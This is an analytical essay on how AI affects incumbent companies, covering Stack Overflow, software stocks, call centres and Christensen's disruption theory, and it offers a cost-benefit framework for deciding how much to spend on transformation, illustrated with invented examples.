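Questions on Stack Overflow fell by 70% in two years while its revenue grew by 22%. In 2025 users asked only 108,981 questions, and revenue kept growing. Prosus, a subsidiary of Naspers, owns both Stack Overflow and GoodHabitz, a training company. Naspers' *Annual financial statements 2026* (2026) reports the two together. Their combined revenue rose 11% to $189 million in the year to March 2026, mainly because of Stack Overflow, and both made a profit.

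Stack Overflow could lose its questions without losing its revenue because asking them was free. The company sells employers a private version of the site, now called Stack Internal, and licenses its archive to AI developers. ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* quotes Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, as saying that engineers at more than 25,000 organisations use Stack Internal, and that Google Cloud, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the company's data partners. AI has therefore replaced the free service while bringing the company new paying customers.

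How long this can last depends partly on whether the archive stays useful. It holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, but more and more of them will describe old versions of programming tools. Chandrasekar has argued that the site lost mostly simple questions and that programmers still bring it the complex ones, which would be the most valuable for training AI. In July 2026, however, the site received little more than 1% of the roughly 111,000 questions it averaged per month in 2022. Unless nearly all the earlier questions were simple, it has lost most of the complex ones too.

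AI was not the only cause. The number of questions asked on Stack Overflow each year had already fallen 39% between 2016 and 2022, about 8% a year. New users complained of hostile moderators. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* adds that programmers had begun to learn from videos and to ask questions in friendlier groups on Discord and Telegram, while Stack Overflow stopped innovating. These causes explain the slow decline fairly well, but not why it accelerated so sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Questions fell 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025.

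Stack Overflow has no share price of its own, but its owner, Prosus, has to estimate its value. Prosus agreed to buy it for about $1.8 billion in 2021 and had written off $1.178 billion by March 2024, blaming interest rates and the economy. In the year to March 2026, Naspers wrote off another $482 million, mainly on Stack Overflow and GoodHabitz, and blamed generative AI. Both businesses were growing, according to the same accounts, but a write-down is a judgement about future earnings. That judgement may be wrong, and the earlier write-downs suggest that Prosus would have lost money on the purchase even without AI.

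### The fall in software shares

On Friday, 30 January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins that adapted Claude Cowork, an AI assistant that writes documents and organises files, to legal, sales, marketing and data work. The following Tuesday, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the news agency Reuters, fell by nearly 18%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). Zahn (2026) reported in *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* that shares in LegalZoom, which sells legal services online, fell by more than 15%.

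The losses spread well beyond legal companies. The S&P 500 software and services index fell for six straight days, losing $830 billion of market value, according to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*. By 10 February, Cyber Daily's *Anthropic's latest products cause stock market slump as traditional SaaS offerings questioned* (2026) put the loss since 28 January at about $1 trillion.

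That count starts two days before Anthropic released the plug-ins, so the plug-ins can't have caused all of it. According to a market report on bbc.bm (2026), SAP, Europe's largest software maker, had lost about $40 billion of its value a week earlier because of a disappointing forecast for cloud revenue. The same report says investors were worried about newer firms built around AI and about clients writing their own software. Newer firms are ordinary competition, but clients writing their own software would be a pivotal change.

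The plug-ins had been available for only two trading days when Thomson Reuters fell, so the fall reflected investors' expectations rather than lost sales. A share price can fall a long way without any change in sales. For example, investors who want a 10% return would value a company that earns 10 a year at 100. Suppose they then decide there is a 30% chance that AI will wipe out its earnings after five years. Five years of earnings are worth about 38 today, so the company would now be worth 70% of 100 plus 30% of 38, or about 81. Its shares would fall by 19%, even though these investors still think it will probably be fine and expect no loss of sales for five years.

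An 18% fall is therefore much weaker evidence of a pivotal change than Chegg's revenue. Sales figures will also take time to show who was right, because companies often buy business software on contracts of a year or more. A client that decided to leave in February 2026 might keep paying into 2027.

*Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* describes how software shares dropped again between 20 and 24 February, then recovered part of the loss when Anthropic announced partnerships with some of the same companies. The partnerships suggest that Anthropic still needed something these companies had, or at least found it easier to work with them than to replace them. It is still unclear who will keep the profit. If lawyers start using Westlaw mainly through an AI assistant, Thomson Reuters could keep them as customers but lose much of its power to set the price.

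### Call centres

Call centres are a more ambiguous case, partly because automation that makes one company more productive can take business away from another. Klarna's AI assistant made its customer service more productive, but it meant lost business for any outside contractor that had been supplying Klarna with agents. The contractor could buy the same AI, but Klarna would have little reason to pay the contractor for it.

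Investors saw the risk early, and shares in Teleperformance, a French company that runs call centres around the world, fell sharply when Klarna first announced its assistant in February 2024. Employment has fallen much more slowly. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, found that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries. In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell by just under 4%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 in 2026, according to official figures in Contact Center Pipeline (2026). The trade magazine also cites an estimate from WDGC that the true decline may be closer to 10%.

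American contact centres can cut staff without many layoffs because 30% to 45% of their workers leave each year. A company that replaced nine of every ten leavers would shrink by 3% to 4.5% annually. At that rate, a 5.3% fall would take less than two years.

Employment in the outsourcing industry in the Philippines, a major centre for outsourced calls, nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. The industry added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to its association's figure in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, 2026). That is growth of about 3%, compared with the average of 7 or 8% a year needed to nearly double in nine years, so growth appears to have slowed considerably.

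The growth seems more likely to come from companies moving work to cheaper countries than from AI raising demand for support. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, describes continued hiring abroad, and Outsource Accelerator notes that large American companies have cut thousands of support jobs at home. Some economists instead explain the growth with the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. By this reasoning, AI makes each call cheaper, so companies offer more support and need more people. That may happen in places, but if it were the main explanation, worldwide employment should be rising as well.

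Employment figures also can't show whether outsourcing companies are losing calls or handling the same number with fewer people. It would be more informative to know how many calls clients pay outsourcers to handle and who handles the rest.

### How the boundary moves

Ojomo, of the Christensen Institute, predicts that AI tools will move into companies' core work. He bases this partly on the example of Netflix, which began by mailing DVDs to a small group of customers whom the rental chain Blockbuster thought unimportant. All of his examples are technologies that succeeded, and a fair test would also include those that started out worse than the existing product and stayed worse. He admits that it is hard to predict how quickly AI tools will improve, so his theory gives a company little help with timing. Incumbents are also not dismissing AI as Blockbuster dismissed Netflix. Chegg, for example,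 adopted it within weeks.

The direction he predicted still looks right, and later measurements show how fast the change can be. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects that clients had paid for at least as well as the professionals did. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, about twice the rate of the next-best models in the company's comparison.

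A seller might not notice such progress at first. Suppose a client pays a freelancer 200 for a job. The client could try AI first, spending 5 on the model and 20 on the time to check the result, and hire the freelancer only if the result is not good enough.

| AI's success rate | Average cost of trying AI first | Jobs the freelancer keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% | 220 | All |
| 12.5% | 200 | All, but the client has no reason to prefer either |
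| 21% | 183 | 79% |
| 41.3% | 142 | 59% |

AI's success rate can rise fivefold, from 2.5% to 12.5%, without the freelancer losing any work. Just above 12.5%, clients start trying AI first, and the freelancer loses an eighth of the work at once. Steady sales are therefore poor evidence that a seller is safe. In practice clients differ, so the loss would be more gradual than in this example.

Models also become cheaper. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This matters little to the freelancer above, because the model costs only 5 and most of the client's expense is checking. But on a long job the model might have to work for hours, at a cost of 130. With checking, an attempt then costs 150 and is worth making only if AI succeeds more than 75% of the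 time. A year later the same model costs 10, an attempt costs 30, and a success rate of 15% is enough. An AI system that succeeds on 41.3% of such jobs would not be worth trying at first, but a year later it clearly would be, even if its success rate stayed the same.

Epoch AI found that in January 2025 a model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents a question. No expert would have answered for 30 cents, so for short questions the further fall in price probably took few additional customers from experts.

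### Liability, trust and regulation

Neither measure includes what happens after the client accepts the work. A contract written by AI may look as good as a lawyer's but contain an error that costs the client a lot of money two years later. A client who hired a lawyer may be able to sue, and the lawyer probably has insurance. A client who relied on AI alone would have to accept the risk or pay somebody to check the contract properly. If checking costs 100 in the freelancer example instead of 20, trying AI first makes sense only above a success rate of 52.5%, so at 41.3% the freelancer would still keep every job.

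Users of Chegg and Stack Overflow could easily check AI's answers, or had little to lose if the answers were wrong. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, and a student who copies a wrong answer loses a few marks. Neither is legally required to consult a licensed professional. This may partly explain why these companies lost users to AI early, and may be a reason to expect customers who need a legal opinion or a medical diagnosis to switch more slowly.

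Regulation often protects less of a firm's business than it seems to. A law may require a licensed auditor to sign a company's accounts, but it doesn't require the company to buy bookkeeping, tax planning or routine advice from the auditor's firm.

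## Should a company act as if its survival is at stake?

People who warn managers about becoming the next Kodak usually want them to spend more on AI, and sooner, because the company may not survive otherwise. That spending is a bet, and one company's failure is weak evidence about whether the bet is a good one.

### What one failure can prove

Suppose 1,000 incumbents hear that a new technology threatens them. For 900 of them, it is a false alarm. The other 100 face a pivotal change, with these invented results:

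| | Failed | Survived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responded strongly | 45 | 15 |
| Did little | 30 | 10 |

In this example, three-quarters of the companies in each row fail, so responding makes no difference. But someone who studied only the 30 companies that did little and failed would see that all of them had ignored the warning, and might conclude that this caused their failure. The 10 that did little and survived make a less interesting story, and hardly anyone remembers the 900 false alarms. Without counting those 900, a manager can't tell how often such warnings come true.

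Kodak belongs in the top row, though people often put it in the bottom one. It set up a separate digital division in the 1990s, on the recommendation of management experts, and Shih ran it. The journalist Dan Kennedy is therefore wrong to write, in an essay republished by WGBH (2020), that Kodak "paid no attention to digital technology." King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, adds that Clayton Christensen himself worked with Kodak on its digital plan and praised how the company carried it out. So Kodak followed at least some of the advice that people now use its case to support.

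### Checking Christensen's examples

Christensen's theory of disruption is the best-known general version of the warning, and it has a similar problem with selected cases. In the New Yorker in June 2014, the Harvard historian Jill Lepore accepted that the theory explains some business failures but argued that Christensen had built it on a few handpicked cases, many of them flawed (Poynter, 2014). She wrote that disk-drive companies he described as victims of disruption had done quite well, and that he had ignored labour disputes in the steel industry. She also thought the theory's promise, "disrupt, and you will be saved," appealed to frightened people.

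Christensen was furious about Lepore's criticism. In an interview quoted in Business Insider's *Clayton Christensen*, he agreed that people overused the word "disruption" but said his later work had already answered every one of her points about his first book. Lepore had noted that U.S. Steel was still the country's largest steelmaker. Christensen replied that it survived only in high-end sheet steel and that competitors had driven it out of everything else. Disruption, he said, is "a process, not an event." He may be right about steel, but his reply makes the theory hard to test, since a company that still leads its industry can count as partly disrupted.

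Christensen had also predicted that the iPhone would fail. He later explained that he had seen it as an improved smartphone, when it was really a cheaper and more portable alternative to a laptop. A scholar can reasonably learn this in hindsight, but a manager at a phone company would have needed to know it before the iPhone succeeded. Lepore's examples are also inconclusive. EdSurge (2014) quotes Will Oremus of Slate, who thought her "cherry-picked counterexamples" did no more to refute the theory than Christensen's examples did to prove it.

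Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh examined Christensen's theory more systematically in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). Christensen had argued that statistical tests of his theory were too blunt and that detailed cases supported it, so King and Baatartogtokh took all 77 cases from his first two books (the second written with Michael Raynor) and questioned about 80 experts on them. Most of the experts were academics, and the rest included financial analysts and people who had worked in the industries or written their histories. The interviewers did not mention disruption until the end.

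| What the theory expects | Cases where the experts disagreed | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 24 (31%) | Local butchers, who had used the same methods for decades |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 60 (78%) | Surgery, where one doctor asked whether this would mean "too little risk of death" |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 30 (39%) | Postal services, after email |
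| Incumbents floundered | 29 (38%) | Department stores, after catalogue sales |

Only seven cases, or 9%, matched the theory on all four points. In *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, written with Bienenstock and Zuckerman, Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere objected that the theory has more than four elements and that 79 experts were too few for 77 industries. With about one expert per case, some of the judgements are probably wrong. But the theory would fit most of the cases by mistake only if the experts were wrong very often, and mostly in the same direction. Christensen and Raynor had chosen the cases to illustrate the theory, so a random sample would probably have fitted it less well.

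The 9% figure measures how often Christensen's explanation was right, not the chance that a threat is real. Incumbents still floundered in 48 of the 77 cases. Hand animators, for example, lost work to cheaper computer animation even though Christensen's explanation didn't fit, since their drawings had never been better than audiences needed. Two other figures are more useful to a worried manager. Incumbents avoided floundering in 38% of the cases, even though the cases came from books about disruption. In 39%, the experts doubted that incumbents could have responded at all.

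King and Baatartogtokh also found several false alarms. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt X-ray imaging, but X-ray technology improved and ultrasound remained a specialised tool. In an earlier article, Christensen and a colleague warned disk-drive companies that it was dangerous to ignore 1.8-inch drives. When Gary Marks, a marketing executive at one of those companies, disagreed, the two told him he was making the mistake they were warning against. Marks was right, and manufacturers no longer make 1.8-inch drives.

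King and Baatartogtokh recommend treating the theory as "a warning rather than a prediction." A manager who agrees still has to decide how much to spend in response.

### When a transformation pays

The decision depends on four quantities:

- p is the chance of a pivotal change.
- L is the loss it would cause if the company did nothing.
- e is the share of that loss that the company's response would prevent.
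- C is the cost of the response.

Suppose a company has a probability p of losing an amount L if it does nothing, so its expected loss is p × L. Transforming itself costs C and reduces that expected loss by a fraction e, which saves p × e × L on average. The transformation is therefore worth its cost only if p is greater than C / (e × L).

With a loss of 100 and a cost of 10, the required chance of a pivotal change depends heavily on e.

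| Share of the loss prevented (e) | Chance of a pivotal change needed to break even (p) |
| --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 100% |

In the last row, even a manager who was certain that the change was coming would only break even.

People who cite Kodak are usually arguing that p is higher than managers think. They tend to assume that e is high too, so that a bolder Kodak would have survived. But Kodak led the American market in digital cameras and still earned very little from them, so its history is evidence about e as much as about p. Suppose a manager who learns this doubles p from 20% to 40% but lowers e from 0.5 to 0.2. The most it is worth spending on a transformation then falls from 10 to 8, even though the manager is more worried than before.

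Like Kodak, newspapers and Bethlehem Steel are discouraging examples. Newspapers traditionally got about 40% of their revenue from classified ads, and then the website Craigslist let most people advertise for free. A newspaper could have made its own classified ads free, but one of the main purposes of those ads was to pay for journalism. When a reporter asked Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, whether he could have saved Bethlehem Steel, he answered, "I don't think Christ could have done it." Bethlehem's shrinking workforce had to support a growing number of retirees.

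An incumbent can also respond sensibly and still fail because it has so many competitors. In at least 30% of the 77 cases, King and Baatartogtokh found many newcomers trying different business models at once. If an incumbent and 99 start-ups each try a different model and only one works, the chance that the incumbent picked it is 1%, assuming it is as good at choosing as they are.

However, e depends on the particular response as well as the company. Fujifilm faced the same fall in film sales as Kodak and survived through copiers, medical equipment and materials. Its chief executive, whom King quotes, thought digital photography was "not enough to support a big company." The lesson to respond more boldly omits the most important part, which is what the company should do.

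C can be lower or higher than a project's budget. If an AI project costs 10 but saves 6 in ordinary expenses whether or not a pivotal change comes, only the remaining 4 counts as the cost of protection. With e at 0.5, the project is then justified if the chance of such a change is at least 8%. This favours projects that would be useful anyway, as many AI projects are. A response can also cost more than its budget if it uses up money that the company will need later, as Kodak's home printers did.

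### Small steps, large bets and retreat

A company can usually delay the decision to transform itself. It can first spend a little to find out whether the change is coming, and commit only if it is.

In an example with the same loss of 100, a full transformation today costs 10 and would prevent half the loss. Alternatively, the company can spend 2 on trials that will reveal whether the change is coming, then spend 10 on the transformation if it is. Because the transformation would start later, it would prevent only 40% of the loss.

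| Chance of a pivotal change | Expected gain from transforming now | Expected gain from trials first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | −7.5 | −0.5 |
| 10% | −5 | 1 |
| 20% | 0 | 4 |
| 40% | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 20 | 16 |

Trials are the better choice until the chance of a pivotal change reaches 40%. But this depends on getting a clear answer in time. If waiting cut the preventable share to 10%, the company would lose 2 on average whatever the probability of a pivotal change, because the late transformation would only break even. Real trials also give unclear answers, and a manager who dislikes the result can order another trial.

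AI suits this approach better than film did, because a company can try a model for a few weeks without building a factory. A firm could have its own staff do sample jobs with the AI that clients can buy, which would cost very little compared with a transformation.

When no response would prevent much of the loss, it may be better to sell the business. Suppose it is worth 100 if the change never comes and nothing if it does. Owners who think the change has a 60% chance of coming would value the business at 40. With e at 0.1, a transformation would reduce that value to 36. A buyer who thinks the chance is only 30% would pay up to 70. The owners need to find someone more optimistic, which Kodak's managers failed to do in the mid-1990s.

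Owners can also stop making long-term investments in the business and take the cash. If a company earns 20 a year and puts 8 of it into equipment and products that will pay off only after five years, stopping that investment frees 40 over five years. This doesn't prevent any of the loss, and if the change never comes, the company has let a good business decline. This approach also makes little sense where fixed costs are as high as they were in film plants.

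King and Baatartogtokh think managers should first calculate "the value of winning", meaning what the new market would be worth to them if they succeeded. They criticise Christensen for assuming that a company in any industry should fight for its market. One of their experts thought Sony should have seen that it had no advantage in flat screens and prepared to leave. Another, who had studied how companies respond to new technology, said weaker ones tend to "play out their hands" in the old market, and that managers on average choose well. People rarely write case studies about chief executives who retreated by selling at a good price.

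### Does fear help?

These calculations assume that a company will act on them. Clark Gilbert, then at Harvard Business School, studied newspapers' response to the internet to learn whether a sense of threat helps companies act. His research with Christensen included field studies of 18 newspaper companies, a statistical study of the 100 largest metropolitan papers in the United States, and 71 interviews. He describes the results in Nieman Reports.

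Gilbert found that managers who saw the internet as an opportunity tended to spend too little on it. Managers who saw it as a threat spent aggressively, but on something very close to the existing newspaper. In autumn 2000, 54% of the online managers he surveyed called the internet a powerful or extremely powerful threat to their organisation. At about half the papers, more than three-quarters of the website's content came straight from the printed edition.

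Websites that newspapers ran separately from print scored more than twice as high on Gilbert's measure of innovation, after he allowed for market size, launch date and the number of online staff, among other things. They also had nearly four million more page views a month. But even separate websites were less innovative if their managers kept worrying about the effect on print. These managers had less to protect than they thought, since Gilbert found only seven matches out of a possible 200 when he compared the 25 largest print advertisers with the 25 largest online advertisers at his field sites.

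His results concern innovation and traffic, not profit. A newspaper could have run an excellent separate website and still lost its classified advertising to Craigslist. The papers that separated their websites may also have had better managers to begin with. *Inertia and Incentives* describes the overall record of separate units as mixed, because they often keep the parent company's assumptions about the market and the right business model.

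Lorenz Graf-Vlachy and his co-authors later repeated the study with German booksellers and European mobile phone companies and only partly confirmed its findings, according to ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*. Managers released money in response to a possible loss only when they felt they had a moderate amount of control. A possible gain could also lead them to release money, as long as they felt in control. If this holds more widely, it is a problem for the Kodak warning, because a story about technology destroying a large company is unlikely to make managers feel in control.

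There is still a serious case for alarm. The people who estimate the risk inside a company often have careers in the old business. The meatpackers Swift and Armour dismissed boxed beef partly because they had tried something similar and failed, and according to an industry historian they later "slapped their foreheads." If managers report a 10% risk when the true figure is 30%, a frightening story may bring the company's estimate closer to the truth. Large organisations can also postpone uncomfortable decisions in many ways, and Gilbert's research suggests that calm optimism leads to small budgets.

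It may also be reasonable for a company to spend more than the expected loss to protect itself, as people do when they insure their houses. An investor with shares in a hundred companies can accept that a few will fail. Employees and the towns where they live can't spread their risk in the same way, so they have more reason to want protection. But this justifies spending on a transformation only if the transformation makes the company more likely to survive.

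Gilbert recommends using the threat to obtain funding and then managing the new business as an opportunity. That makes sense when a company needs to build a new business, which productivity automation doesn't require. Alarm seems most useful for getting a company to investigate. It is much less useful for deciding what to build, because frightened managers tend to fund a new version of what they already sell.

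### Three companies

At the end of his article, Shih gives four questions for managers in industries facing major technological change. They suit this decision well, because the first two mostly concern p, while the other two help to estimate L and e. In plain terms, he asks:

1. Is a general-purpose technology replacing our core technology?
2. Is our business moving to digital, modular technology that makes it easier for newcomers to enter?
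3. Do we have an old business with expensive equipment, and can we shrink it without raising unit costs too much?
4. As the technology changes, who gains bargaining power among our suppliers, partners and customers, and will their interests push us to act against our own?

The table applies them to three hypothetical companies: a regional hospital, an agency that sells freelancers' translations, and a payroll software vendor that charges clients per user.

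| Question | Regional hospital | Translation agency | Software vendor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does a general-purpose technology replace the core? | Only in parts, such as reading scans | Yes, for most ordinary text | Partly, since AI can write code but clients still need correct payroll |
| Can newcomers enter more easily? | Not for surgery or emergency care | Yes, and clients can do the work themselves | Yes, though clients may be slow to switch |
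| Is the old business hard to shrink? | Yes, very | No, it pays freelancers by the job | Yes, because losing a client saves little |
| Who gains bargaining power? | Possibly whoever directs patients to hospitals | Clients and AI companies | Possibly the maker of the AI assistant that clients use |

The next table assigns numbers to these answers. The numbers are guesses to illustrate the reasoning. Each company's loss is set at 100.

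| | Chance of a pivotal change (p) | Share of the loss prevented (e) | Most it is worth spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regional hospital | 5% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Translation agency | 80% | 0.1 | 8 |
| Software vendor | 30% | 0.5 | 15 |

The agency is in by far the most danger, but the vendor has more reason to spend heavily on a transformation, because the spending is more likely to change what happens to the company.

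**The hospital** should mostly treat AI as productivity automation, since patients will still need physical care. Its main weakness is its fixed costs, which could put it in serious trouble even if it kept nine-tenths of its income. Suppose it takes in 100 a year and spends 97, of which 80 is fixed. If AI services took over routine appointments worth a tenth of its income, its income would fall by 10 but its variable costs by only 1.7, and it would lose 5.3 a year.

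The estimate for the hospital would change if regulators let AI systems diagnose and prescribe without a doctor, or if insurers began paying for AI consultations at home. Managers should find out how much routine appointments contribute to the hospital's fixed costs. They should also be careful about applying the formula to money alone. About 9% of King and Baatartogtokh's cases involved non-profit organisations or regulated utilities, which have goals other than shareholder value. If a public or charitable hospital closed, patients would lose much more than its owners, so L is larger than it appears in the accounts. Profit alone would not justify running the hospital down for cash.

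**The translation agency** is the closest of the three to Kodak, since a general-purpose technology can do what it sells. Its great advantage over Kodak is that it can shrink cheaply. Building its own AI translation system for 10 would be a poor investment at e = 0.1, because clients can already get the same thing from AI companies. Concentrating on legal and medical documents might cost only 2 and save 30% of the loss, which would be worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above about 7%. For the rest of its business, the agency can keep serving clients for as long as they stay and avoid signing a long lease.

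If the clients who left are now using AI and are satisfied with it, the agency should shrink faster. If they come back after expensive errors, or pay the agency to check what AI has translated, e is higher than 0.1 and the agency has a business to invest in. It should be more worried if AI companies start accepting legal responsibility for mistakes, because that would threaten the legal and medical work too.

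**The software vendor** has the hardest decision. Its clients could write their own payroll software with AI, but they would need someone to keep it up to date with the tax rules, and mistakes would anger all their employees. A more likely danger is that clients keep the vendor's software but use it through an AI company's assistant. Fewer people would then need to log in, so a vendor that charges per user would lose revenue even if it kept all its clients.

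The vendor can't shrink easily, because most of its costs go to developing software that it needs whether it has 500 clients or 1,000. The bookseller Borders had a similar problem when Amazon arrived. One of King and Baatartogtokh's experts said Borders "needed all of their customers" to cover its fixed costs. A vendor with large debts would be in an even worse position.

This makes small steps attractive. The vendor could connect its product to an AI assistant for a few clients and try charging by the payslip instead of by the user. King suggests that incumbents consider working with new entrants, but Adner and Lieberman warn that a partner that once helped a company can later take its profits. So the vendor should check who would control the client's data, and whether the client could change payroll software without changing its assistant.

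Clients sign yearly contracts, so logins would fall before sales did. If several small clients replaced the product with their own software and still used it a year later, the vendor should raise p well above 30%. If they abandoned that software after the first change in the tax rules, the vendor could spend less on protecting itself and more on making its own work cheaper.
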